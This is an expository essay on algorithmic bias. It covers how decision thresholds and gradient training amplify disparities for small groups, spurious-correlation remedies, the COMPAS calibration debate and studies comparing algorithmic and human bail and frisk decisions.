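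None of these experiments compared social groups, so they don't test whether weak features accumulate in the same way when they point towards "reject" for one group's members. This is plausible, but applying the finding to an institution requires assuming it. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) analyses a separate problem, the neglect of small groups.

### Is the threshold to blame?

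One could object that the model in the two-group example learned nothing false. Its average probability is exactly 75% for group A and 25% for group B, however weak the features are. The exaggeration appears only when somebody turns its probabilities into decisions by saying yes to every case above 50%.

*The Balance Property* (Wüthrich, 2026) restates an old theorem about a family of models that includes logistic regression. When such a model fits its training data as well as possible, its average prediction equals the average outcome in that data. If a feature records the group, the averages also match within each group. The theorem does not cover new data or a model whose training stopped early.

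A threshold can turn a small difference between groups into a large one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes two groups whose probabilities lie just above and just below 50%. If everyone in one group has a probability of 51% and everyone in the other has 49%, only the first group passes a 50% threshold, so a 2-point gap in probability becomes a 100-point gap in decisions.

Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*. Even if a model is calibrated, choosing the most likely answer for each person can over-represent the most common one. The excess is never larger than the average probability that the model gives to wrong answers, so a perfect model produces no excess. If the features carry no information, the model gives everyone the most common answer. Dong and colleagues distinguish this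 effect from the amplification that Leino and colleagues observed. However, the unavoidable part of that amplification, about which the objection is right, appears to be the same effect, because the Bayes-optimal classifier in Proposition 1 is also calibrated.

Learning can also contribute to the exaggeration. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (Jia, Meng and colleagues, 2020) measured both stages in a model that labels activities in photographs, the kind of system known for overpredicting women in pictures of cooking. The average amplification was 0.097 in the model's final answers and 0.032 in its probabilities, where a perfect fit would have had none. Adjusting the probabilities to remove nearly all of the 0.032 lowered the figure for the final answers only to 0.067, so most of the exaggeration came from the forced choice of a single answer.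 Jia and colleagues suspect that overfitting explains the part due to learning, because the probabilities became more extreme as the model began to memorise its training data, but they have not proved it.

Some classifiers don't exaggerate a group difference even when they must give a single answer. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) mislabelled 30% of the cats in a set of pictures as objects, then trained a neural network to sort the pictures into animals and objects until it matched every label in the training set. The most accurate guess for a cat would still be "animal" every time, but the network labelled roughly 30% of new cats as objects, as if it were drawing answers at random in the proportions of its training data. Proposition 1 describes the most accurate guesser, and a network that has memorised its records may behave quite differently. An institution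 using such a network might avoid exaggerating a group difference, but the network could also repeat false labels that the most accurate guesser would have ignored.

Most institutions, however, need a yes-or-no decision. If a model gives an applicant a probability of 75%, the school still has to either interview them or not. Ranking the applicants doesn't help either, because in the two-group example, taking the top half of the list selects exactly the same people as a threshold of 0.5.

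Dong and colleagues studied a commercial file of American voters in which each person's race is guessed from information such as name and address. In North Carolina, where voters can report their race when they register, the file labelled 28.2% fewer people as African American than described themselves that way, a shortfall of more than 400,000. Inaccurate probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of this shortfall, and assigning everyone their most likely race accounted for the other 11.9. *ℓBISG* (2026) shows that such labels can also hide discrimination, because an auditor who uses them to compare how an institution treats different races will underestimate the difference, even when the probabilities are exactly right.

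Twitter had a similar problem when it cropped photographs around the point its model scored as most eye-catching. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, found that people in the same photograph usually had only slightly different scores, but the crop centred on the person with the highest score every time anyone posted the picture. They recommended that the company stop cropping this way.

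An institution could instead make each decision at random, using the model's probability for that person. In the North Carolina data, this would have kept the model's overall rates but lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 77.6%. Dong and colleagues found a better method, which considers everyone together and assigns labels so that the totals match the probabilities. Its accuracy was 84.1%, so almost all of the exaggeration caused by the forced choice could be avoided while losing only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy.

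Matching the rates is harder to defend when the decision is about an interview or a loan. With a separation of 1, an institution could accept the highest-scoring 75% of group A and 25% of group B, and accuracy would fall only from 77.7% to 75.4%. But this requires a threshold of about 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B, so an applicant with a probability of 0.5 would be rejected in group A and accepted in group B. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves that when scores are calibrated within each group, the threshold with the lowest expected loss is the same for every group and depends only on the losses assigned to false positives and false negatives.

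The institution still chooses how much each kind of error matters. The earlier example of a school that would rather waste interviews than miss good candidates used a threshold of 0.25. At that threshold, 99% of group A and 40% of group B would get a yes, a gap of 58 points instead of 78.

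## The view that training adds bias: why frequent features come first and small groups last

A threshold can only exaggerate a difference that the recorded outcomes already contain, but training can produce a model that works badly for a group just because the group is small, even when its outcomes match everyone else's. In the invented records, 900 applicants are from group X and 100 are from group Y, and both groups have an interview rate of 30%. Training on these records usually fits the model to X first, and if training stops early, the model may never fit Y properly.

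### How the majority steers training

At each step of gradient descent, the computer calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. The loss is an average over records, so its gradient is an average too:

gradient = 0.9 × (average gradient for X) + 0.1 × (average gradient for Y)

Suppose that lowering a weight would reduce the model's error on X's records as much as raising it would reduce the error on Y's. The weight then falls at 80% of the speed it would if all the records came from X. It would rise only if Y's average gradient were more than nine times as large as X's, which can happen later in training, because X's gradient shrinks as the model's errors on X disappear.

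Bachoc and colleagues worked out how much later. They split the loss into two parts, L = L₁ + L₀, where L₁ adds up the majority's losses and L₀ the minority's, both divided by the total number of records. Training on L₁ alone leads to what they call a stereotypical predictor, which fits the majority as if nobody else existed. Training on L can lead to a "representative" predictor, which takes account of everyone. They prove that if the minority's part of the loss is small enough, each stereotypical predictor has exactly one representative partner, and the two have similar weights:

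‖θ₁ − θ‖ ≤ 4τ / δ

- θ₁ stands for the weights of the stereotypical predictor and θ for those of its representative partner. The left-hand side is the distance between them.
- τ is an upper limit on the gradient and the curvature of the minority's part of the loss. It falls as the minority gets smaller, or if its members differ little from one another.
- δ is a lower limit on how sharply the majority's part of the loss curves around the stereotypical predictor.

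The short distance from the stereotypical predictor to the optimum is part of the problem. Near that predictor, the majority's gradient is almost zero and the minority's is small, so the weights barely move. Bachoc and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single weight, x. The majority's loss is x²/2, which is lowest at 0. The minority's loss is s(x − c)²/2, which is lowest at c, and s is small because the minority is small. With s = 0.01, the total loss is lowest at about 0.01c. If training starts at −2c and each step is 0.01 times the gradient, the weight takes about 525 steps to reach the stereotype at 0. It then takes about 450 more to cover 99% of the remaining distance, even though that distance is about 200 times shorter than the distance from −2c to 0.

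They also tested the idea on a set of small photographs in which the minority made up about 3%, using ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 11 million weights. They trained the network on the majority alone, then on the full set. Over 30 runs, it needed an average of 469 further epochs (passes through the data) to reach the representative predictor, although the weights of the two predictors differed by only 0.6%.

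That starting point was deliberately unfavorable. In an ordinary run from random weights, the network took about 100 epochs to reach 99% accuracy overall and 140 to reach it for the minority. This 40% delay is probably a better guide to normal practice than the 469 epochs.

Bachoc and colleagues call such a delay the catch-up overcost. They measured it on a standard ten-class set of photographs, after removing most of the pictures in one class. The table shows the extra training needed to reach 90% accuracy on that class, as a percentage of the training needed to reach 90% accuracy overall.

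| Network | Weights | Minority is 0.1% of the data | 1.1% | 3.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.5 million | 450% | 275% | 166% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 292% | 164% | 113% |
| ResNet-101 | 42 million | 145% | 90% | 64% |

When the class made up 8% of the data instead of the 10% it would have in a balanced set, there was no delay. Size wasn't the only factor, though. Two other minorities each made up about 3% of their datasets, but the overcost was 45% for bluish satellite images and 416% for women with high incomes in American census data. The second case mixes the two kinds of imbalance. Women with low incomes counted as part of the majority, so a model that linked being a woman to having a low income would have been wrong about exactly the people in the minority.

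The choice of training method also affects the delay. In *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026) compared plain gradient descent with idealised versions of AdamW and Muon, two methods that rescale each step. Idealised AdamW moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to decide the direction. A weight that matters only for a small group has a small gradient, so plain gradient descent moves it slowly, while idealised AdamW moves it as fast as every other weight.

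Lezane and colleagues derived upper limits on how long training can favour the majority before any minority has an effect. If the minority's influence on the loss shrinks tenfold, the limit grows a hundredfold for plain gradient descent but only tenfold for the rescaled methods. In linear regression experiments, the rescaled methods' advantage grew almost as fast as these limits predict on one dataset and much more slowly on another. In a test on forest maps, aspen made up 1.6% of the data. Early in training, AdamW classified 64% of the aspen correctly, compared with 51% for stochastic gradient descent. The gap was smaller for the majority, at 91% to 88%.

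### Simple patterns come first

A pattern's simplicity, as well as its frequency, seems to affect how early a model learns it. In *Position*, a paper calling for more research on how training produces a model's behaviour, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) review evidence that networks learn simple statistical patterns before complicated ones. A language model's early predictions follow the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that it is a bias towards common patterns, and that common patterns tend to be simple.

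In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2023) tried to separate the two by giving each group the same number of examples. They built a task from photographs in which one group was easy (flowers or aquatic mammals) and the other was hard (medium-sized mammals or carnivores). The network had to sort both groups into two classes, and a photograph's group gave no information about its class.

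Researchers measured the gap in test accuracy between two groups, first with a separate network trained on each group and then with one network trained on both. Across 30 such tasks, the gap for ResNet-18 was on average 1.19 times as large with joint training (±0.12). For LeNet, a much older and simpler network, the ratio was 0.84, so joint training narrowed the gap. But the simpler networks were inaccurate overall, which may be the only reason their gaps were smaller.

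They then used face photographs, with equal numbers for each race label and the same mix of ages in each group. A ResNet-18 trained to estimate age did worst on faces that annotators had labelled Black. In all but one comparison, joint training widened the gap between these faces and another group more than separate training did. Someone who checked the dataset for balance would have found nothing wrong with it. However, joint training narrowed the gaps between white-labelled faces and the other groups.

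Subramonian and colleagues use nearly the same ratio in their theory:

ADD = |R₂(joint) − R₁(joint)| / |R₂(separate) − R₁(separate)|

R₁ and R₂ are the test errors for the two groups. If separate models have errors of 10% and 14%, and a joint model has errors of 9% and 17%, the gap between the groups is 4 points with separate models and 8 with the joint model, so the ratio is 8/4 = 2. Any ratio above 1 counts as amplification.

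This ratio differs from the amplification that Leino and colleagues measured because it compares errors, not predicted outcomes. A joint model might wrongly reject ten more people from group 2 and wrongly accept ten more. Its error for the group would rise, but its acceptance rate would stay the same. So a ratio of 2 means that decisions about the group are less reliable, not necessarily that the group gets fewer interviews.

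Subramonian and colleagues found that regression models amplified bias between groups of equal size when the groups differed in how much their features varied and in how those features related to the label. Amplification was strongest when the model had many more weights than examples and about as many features as examples. Real networks are more complicated than these models, but the result shows that amplification requires neither a small group nor a misleading correlation.

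A joint model can also reduce the gap. In one of their experiments, a network classified handwritten digits randomly coloured red or green, and the researchers mislabelled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. A model trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red, while a joint model did about equally well on both, because it could learn from the better red labels. However, these errors were random, whereas errors caused by prejudice would go in one direction.

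The evidence on how long to train is mixed. Bell and Sagun found that the ratio peaked early and then fell to just above 1. Bachoc and colleagues recommend longer training, and *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that it made models that label photographs of celebrities more accurate and less biased. But Subramonian and colleagues predict that for models with more weights than examples, amplification grows with training time before levelling off. It is probably safest to measure each group's error on new data at several points during training.

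### Memorising the exceptions

Using new data matters because a large network can get a minority's training examples right without learning anything useful about the minority. Bachoc and colleagues mainly measured training accuracy, so their results show when a network fits the minority's records, but not always whether it would be accurate for new members of the group.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, showed how large this difference can be. They trained networks to tell whether celebrities in photographs were blond. Most blond people in the data were women, so gender was a useful clue, but relying on it gave the wrong answer for blond men, the smallest group. They measured worst-group error, the error rate for the combination of hair colour and gender that the network got wrong most often.

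The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on new photographs. As the network got wider, its average error fell, but its worst-group error rose to more than 60%. The widest networks made no mistakes on the training photographs, including those of blond men. They had memorised these men from accidental details of each photograph, which didn't help them classify anyone else.

A network with enough weights can fit every training example in many ways, and Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the one that requires the least memorising. Suppose gender predicts the wrong hair colour in 300 of 3,000 photographs. A network that relies on gender has to memorise those 300. A network that relies on the hair itself might get 20% of all the photographs wrong because of lighting or hats, so it would have to memorise 600. Training would therefore favour relying on gender. If gender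 predicted the wrong colour in half the photographs, relying on it would mean memorising 1,500, and training would favour relying on the hair.

They proved this for a simplified model, in which training leads to the solution with the smallest weights among all those that fit the training data perfectly. Each memorised example makes the weights larger. The squared size of the weights needed to use the misleading feature grows only with the number of exceptions, while the squared size needed to use the right feature grows with the total number of examples. When the majority makes up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, a large enough model gets at least two-thirds of the worst group wrong, while a small model can keep that error below a quarter.

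The proof requires an extreme majority, but simulations gave a similar result with a 90% majority. When the researchers made the groups equal in size, or removed the misleading feature, larger models had lower worst-group error. Bell and Sagun also found less amplification in wider networks when the groups were balanced. The problem therefore comes from the combination of a large model, a useful shortcut and a small number of exceptions.

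An institution's records may well contain all of these. If selectors accepted few applicants from some group, a large model could memorise the people they accepted and still reject new applicants with the same qualifications. Its training accuracy would be perfect, and testing on held-back records wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem unless somebody looked at the small group separately. For example, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) selected models by their average accuracy on held-back data that contained the same shortcuts as the training data, and ended up with models that depended heavily on those shortcuts. The problem was worst when the shortcut was simple, such as the brightness of a background.

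### Why adding weight can fail when discarding data works

Reweighting, the obvious remedy for a small group, multiplies the loss on each of the group's examples so that every group counts equally. In the applicant example, each record from Y would count nine times as much as one from X. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, worst-group error rose above 60% even with reweighting. Without reweighting, the error was high for both small and large networks.

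Reweighting fails in large networks because they can reduce the loss on every training example almost to zero, and multiplying such a small loss by nine still leaves it close to zero. In the simplified model, training leads to exactly the same solution with or without the extra weight.

Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. For the celebrity photographs, this left 3.4% of the data. It removed most of the photographs in which gender was a good clue, which changed which solution needed the least memorising. A large network trained on the remaining data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained on all the data with reweighting. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

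Discarding more than 96% of the data is a serious drawback, and larger networks trained on all of it were more accurate on average. An institution with only a few dozen examples from some group might have too little data left to train on. Subsampling also requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

Bell and Sagun tested remedies for cases where a model makes more errors on one group even though all the groups are the same size. In their age-estimation test, adding photographs labelled Black until that group was about 1.6 times as large as each of the others narrowed all the gaps. Showing the network that group's existing photographs twice as often also helped, but less. This result goes against the usual advice to aim for groups of equal size.

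### Is bias still a data problem?

In *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the people who design models share responsibility for the models' biases. She doesn't deny that data matters, but she argues that real data will always be messy and that nobody can anticipate every feature that might cause harm. As *Bias in the Machine?* explains her argument, developers can correct the data only if they know in advance which sensitive attributes matter and have complete, reliable labels for them. They rarely have either, and a model may still use proxies for those attributes.

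Hooker therefore wants designers to consider how their choices affect small groups. Her examples include the length of training and differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can influence a model. This limit protects privacy but can make it harder for a model to learn from rare cases.

Compression provides more direct evidence. Engineers often shrink a network so that it will run on a phone, either by pruning it, which deletes the weights closest to zero, or by storing each weight less precisely. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker and colleagues tested both methods, pruning between 30% and 99% of the weights. They trained 30 networks for each setting and took the most common answer for each photograph, because individual networks vary by chance. They then looked for photographs on which the compressed and uncompressed networks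 gave different answers, and concluded that pruning does the most damage to features that are rare in the training data.

The data was the same before and after compression, so the compression must have caused the damage. The result also fits the idea that a network stores exceptions in its spare weights, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

I think Hooker is right that data is not the only cause, but most of the large effects still depend on it. The worst-group error that Sagawa and colleagues measured would not have risen with width if the groups had been balanced. Bell and Sagun's evidence for her view is cleaner, because they balanced the data and still found amplification, but their ratio of 1.19 is fairly small. LeCun had also listed architecture and the training objective among the causes of bias. These experiments further show that the same records can produce very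 different errors for a small group, depending on decisions that engineers usually make for other reasons.

### Which remedies work on pretrained models

Most developers now start from a network already trained on a large general dataset. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) studied two such networks, one for images and one for text, in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. A network's last layer combines the features calculated by the earlier layers into an answer. Earlier researchers had found that networks often already calculate the features needed for minority groups, but the last layer gives too much weight to the shortcuts. Retraining only that layer on held-back data can therefore fix much of the problem with little computation.

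Some of this earlier work suggested that retraining helped even when the held-back data was as unbalanced as the original training data. Hill and colleagues tested this by varying the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority's size, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining generally helped only when its data was better balanced than the original training data. Making the groups equal in size usually worked best, although on one language task it was better to keep more of the majority.

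They also found that no single way of balancing is always best. In earlier experiments that balanced the classes, discarding data hurt the worst-performing group on a set of bird photographs, while adding weight hurt it on celebrity photographs and online comments. Balancing during last-layer retraining was more reliable and could often repair the damage from a poor earlier choice.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts these methods into three kinds: those that need group labels for all the training data, those that need them only for a smaller validation set, and those that need none. Last-layer retraining with balanced groups is of the second kind. An institution that is not allowed to record race, or has never done so, may have to use the third.

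Methods without group labels usually look for examples the model gets wrong and give them more weight. One version of last-layer retraining multiplies each example's weight by exp(−γp), where p is the probability the original model gave to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with a probability of 10% counts about 25 times as much as one with 90%.

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares several methods on the bird photographs, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the background is a misleading clue. These are its results for standard training and for two methods that use no group labels:

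| Method | Worst-group accuracy, background matches 95% of the time | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy, background always matches | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 64.9% | 90.7% | 46.4% | 74.8% |
| CVaR DRO, which concentrates on the examples with the highest losses | 73.1% | 90.7% | 58.0% | 79.0% |
| LfF, which adds weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong | 79.1% | 91.9% | 61.5% | 80.6% |

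The two methods helped the worst group without lowering average accuracy. But when the training data contained no exceptions, even the better method was right about the worst group only 61.5% of the time. A bank that had never lent to some group would have a similar problem, because weighting can only emphasize examples that are already in the data.

Improving accuracy for a small group sometimes lowers it for everyone else. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) adjusts CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, by requiring it to be more confident about minority examples. Average accuracy fell as the required confidence rose. Accuracy for the worst-performing group peaked at a moderate setting, so going further lowered both. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that giving more weight to a group with many errors doesn't necessarily reduce those errors, and that equal group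 sizes are not always the fairest.

All these remedies also assume that the labels are correct. If selectors unfairly rejected qualified applicants from a small group, those applicants' records may look like exceptions in one model and ordinary in another. A method that improves accuracy for that group could make the model better at predicting the unfair rejections.

It is less clear how far the findings extend to the largest models. Lezane and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, and tracked its loss on the rarest 5% of tokens (words and parts of words). With stochastic gradient descent, this loss rose throughout the experiment while the loss on common tokens fell. With two other training methods, AdamW and Muon, it rose at first, then fell. This suggests that size imbalance affects language models too and that a suitable training method can reduce the effect,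 but rare words are not the same as small groups of people.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) looked for shortcuts in large models that answer questions about images. Listing the misleading correlations in the models' training data in advance was impractical, so the researchers started from the models' mistakes and generated new images with and without the suspected shortcut. They kept the cases in which the shortcut changed some model's accuracy by at least 30%. These cases show that large models still use shortcuts, but not how often, because the researchers selected cases with large effects.

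Biderman and colleagues point out that developers still can't predict what data would give a model the behaviour they want. For example, making women 40% of the training pictures for a profession is not enough to make an image generator show women in that profession 40% of the time, and no known training method reliably produces that share. They also cite evidence that bias from the first stage of training persists through later adjustment. Developers choose among resampling, reweighting and the other remedies mostly by trial and error.

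## The view that a disparity can be accurate and that algorithms can reduce human bias

Developers who try to close a gap between groups usually treat it as a fault in the model. Some economists and legal scholars think this is often a mistake, because the groups may really differ in what the model predicts. They also want to compare an algorithm with the officials it would replace, who are also biased, and they think an algorithm's biases are easier to find and fix.

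Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) set out most of this view in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. They accept that records can be biased, especially when an algorithm has to predict a human judgment such as a past hiring decision, but they deny that a group difference in the data proves bias. The US poverty rate is twice as high for Black people as for white people, and the average net worth of Black households is about one-seventh that of white households. They think it would be remarkable if such differences had no effect on how children turn out on average. If there is an effect, any well-calibrated algorithm would make different predictions for the two groups.

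### Statistical discrimination

Statistical discrimination means using a person's group as evidence about that person. The economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the idea in the early 1970s. It explains how an employer who has nothing against a group could still treat its members differently. In Phelps's version, the employer sees a test score that measures skill imperfectly, and the best estimate of an applicant's skill is

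estimate = r × (test score) + (1 − r) × (group average)

Here r is the reliability of the test, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. If r is 0.6 and the group averages are 60 and 50, two applicants who both score 70, one from each group, get estimates of 66 and 62. The gap shrinks toward zero as r approaches 1, just as the most accurate classifier relied less on group membership when its other features were stronger.

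Arrow pointed out that an employer's belief about a group can be self-fulfilling. If employers expect little from a group and don't reward its members for getting training, fewer of them will get it. The low estimate is then accurate, but the employers helped cause the difference.

An accurate estimate can also be illegal to use. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues describe a firm that prefers men as managers because women have been more likely to leave within five years. They consider this unlawful discrimination under US law, whether a person or an algorithm applies the preference. They therefore treat the accuracy of a disparity as a separate question from whether an institution may act on it.

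### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about accurate disparities concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) reanalysed ProPublica's data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. If scores of 5 and above count as high risk, her figures imply that about 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend had a high-risk score, compared with about 23% of the white ones. Among defendants who did reoffend, white defendants were nearly twice as likely as Black defendants to have had a low score.

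Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant the same thing for Black and white defendants, because those who received one reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Flores and colleagues, who also criticised ProPublica, found that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova's analysis broadly confirmed both findings. ProPublica had instead counted how many of the people who did not reoffend had high scores.

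Both sides could be right because the base rates differed. The invented score below has only two levels and is calibrated within each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| High scores | 75 | 25 |
| High scorers who reoffend | 45 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
| Low scores | 25 | 75 |
| Low scorers who reoffend | 5 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Non-reoffenders with a high score (false positive rate) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
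| Reoffenders with a low score (false negative rate) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

In both groups, 40% of the high scores are false alarms. But high scores are three times as common in group A, so it has 30 false alarms to group B's 10. Group A also has fewer people who don't reoffend, which raises its false positive rate further.

Chouldechova gives the general relationship:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

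If two groups have the same positive predictive value (the share of high scorers who reoffend) and the same false negative rate, but different base rates of reoffending, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool produces no false positives or identifies no reoffenders. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the other two measures were equal, this difference would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was about 1.9.

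Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They wanted a score to satisfy three conditions:

- It is calibrated within each group.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups. Call this average y.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups. Call this average x.

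The core of the proof is short. If a score is calibrated, the average score in a group equals the group's base rate, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x. Rearranging gives

p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x

If this holds for two different values of p, then x must be 0 and y must be 1, which means the score predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly. Otherwise, the three conditions are compatible only when the base rates are equal. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also show that a score can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem holds for any method of producing scores, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to an algorithm's.

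The theorem doesn't determine which condition to give up. Chouldechova calculated that keeping PPVs equal while lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. A court could instead use a different cutoff for each group, and she thinks giving up equal PPVs may be the better choice in some cases. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) replace calibration with a weaker condition called Spanning, which keeps some of calibration's useful properties and is compatible with equal error rates even in nontrivial cases.

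### Does fairness require equal error rates?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that calibration within groups is the only one of the usual statistical criteria that fairness might require. He imagined people who each carry a coin with a known bias, and an algorithm that predicts heads or tails from that bias alone.

Suppose two rooms each hold 20 people, and each person has a coin. In room A, ten coins have a 90% chance of landing heads and ten have a 10% chance. In room B, the chances are 60% and 40%. About half the coins in each room will land heads, so the base rates are equal. An algorithm predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. On average, it is wrong about 10% of the people in room A and 40% of the people in room B, and its false positive and false negative rates differ between the rooms in the same way. Yet it is hard to see how the algorithm treats anyone in room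 B unfairly, because it uses the best possible information about every coin, and the coins in room B are harder to predict.

This is a good argument against treating unequal error rates as proof of unfairness, but real algorithms differ from the one in the example. A reply to Hedden, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, holds that his argument doesn't apply to most current automated decision systems, and that the other criteria might be necessary for some of them. One difference is that no label gives a defendant's true chance of reoffending, so COMPAS has to estimate it from what happened to other people with similar records. If those records are less informative about one group, unequal error rates may be a sign that the developer should have collected better information.

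Calibrated predictions can also be careless or unfair. As in Barocas and Selbst's example of university reputation, predictions based only on an applicant's school can be right on average for each school and still overlook every student who did well at a poor one. The statistician Sharad Goel says in the abstract of a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness* that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect, but that calibration does little to guarantee equitable decisions.

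### Checking whether risk explains a gap

Critics object that a difference in the records may not reflect a difference in behaviour. Tests of COMPAS compared its predictions with new arrests, and Chouldechova warns that her results could be misleading if police catch offenders from one group more often. Even a real difference in behaviour may come from earlier injustice. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues reply that remedying the resulting disadvantages is a different task from removing bias that an algorithm has introduced, though they would like algorithms to help with both.

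If a disparity reflects differences in risk, it should shrink when researchers compare people who are equally risky. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, using 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York City police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, and found a weapon in only 1.7% of frisks.

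Jung and colleagues used half the data to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon, then compared frisk rates in the other half among people with the same estimated risk. The gap grew to about 15 percentage points, because white people were more likely to be carrying a weapon but less likely to be frisked. A standard regression that adjusts for everything the officers recorded gives a gap of only 3 to 4 points. It treats details such as "furtive movements" as good reasons for a frisk, even though they correlate with race and predict weapons poorly.

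The risk estimates came from people whom officers had chosen to frisk, so they could be wrong about everyone else. But Jung and colleagues found that large gaps would remain even if the estimates were off by an average of half the rate at which frisks found weapons, so risk didn't explain the disparity here. Evidence of such disparities in decisions made by people, in this case police officers, makes some researchers hopeful about algorithms.

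### The New York bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, asked whether a model could have decided better than New York City judges which defendants to jail before trial and which to release. State law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, so the study uses "crime" mainly to mean failing to return.

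Comparing the model with judges is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. The researchers used the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges are stricter than others. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers can let the model pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judges' 90 to jail. The records show how all 90 behaved, so the researchers can count how many of the remaining 80 missed court. Both kinds of judge saw similar defendants, so if this number is lower than for the 80 released by the strict judges, the model chose better than the strict judges did.

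In a simulation of a citywide policy, using the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities. Black and Hispanic people made up nine in ten of those in jail, so they had the most to gain from a lower jailing rate.

These are upper estimates, and the citywide simulation had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. If judges noticed warning signs in court that the records don't contain, the model's advantage is smaller. But Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a later estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic errors when they predict defendants' behaviour.

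A model isn't always much more accurate than people. In an experiment by Dressel and Farid, 400 online participants read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted whether they would reoffend. They were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but algorithms did better than people on three other datasets. Their advantage was larger when participants weren't told after each guess whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such quick feedback, so the test without it is probably closer to a courtroom.

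### When a judge makes the final decision

The bail simulation replaced judges with a model, but courts normally show the score to a judge, who can ignore it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about a defendant's offence, criminal history and social background, and some also saw a risk estimate. The estimate lowered the chance of incarceration for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4%, and raised it for relatively poor ones from 45.8% to 61.2%. It thus turned a disparity against affluent defendants into a slightly larger one against poor defendants.

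Hiding group membership from an algorithm can also backfire when a biased person uses its predictions. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) explain why in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*. If a manager wrongly believes that women are worse at maths, a prediction based on men and women together gives the manager no reason to reconsider that belief, but separate predictions might.

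In one experiment, participants estimated other people's maths scores with the help of an average for similar test-takers. Women had done better on the test, but participants who saw averages for both sexes combined expected men to do better. Those who saw a separate average for each sex did not clearly expect either to do better. The researchers' preliminary analysis suggests that most participants misunderstood how education and age related to maths scores for each sex, rather than marking down women who were otherwise similar to men. Evaluators should therefore test the decisions people make with an algorithm, because testing the algorithm alone could give the wrong answer.

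Evidence from real use is mixed. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* credits a forecasting tool used for parole decisions in Pennsylvania with reducing violent and non-violent crime. It also describes a biased tool at a New York prison that led officials to wrongly deny parole.

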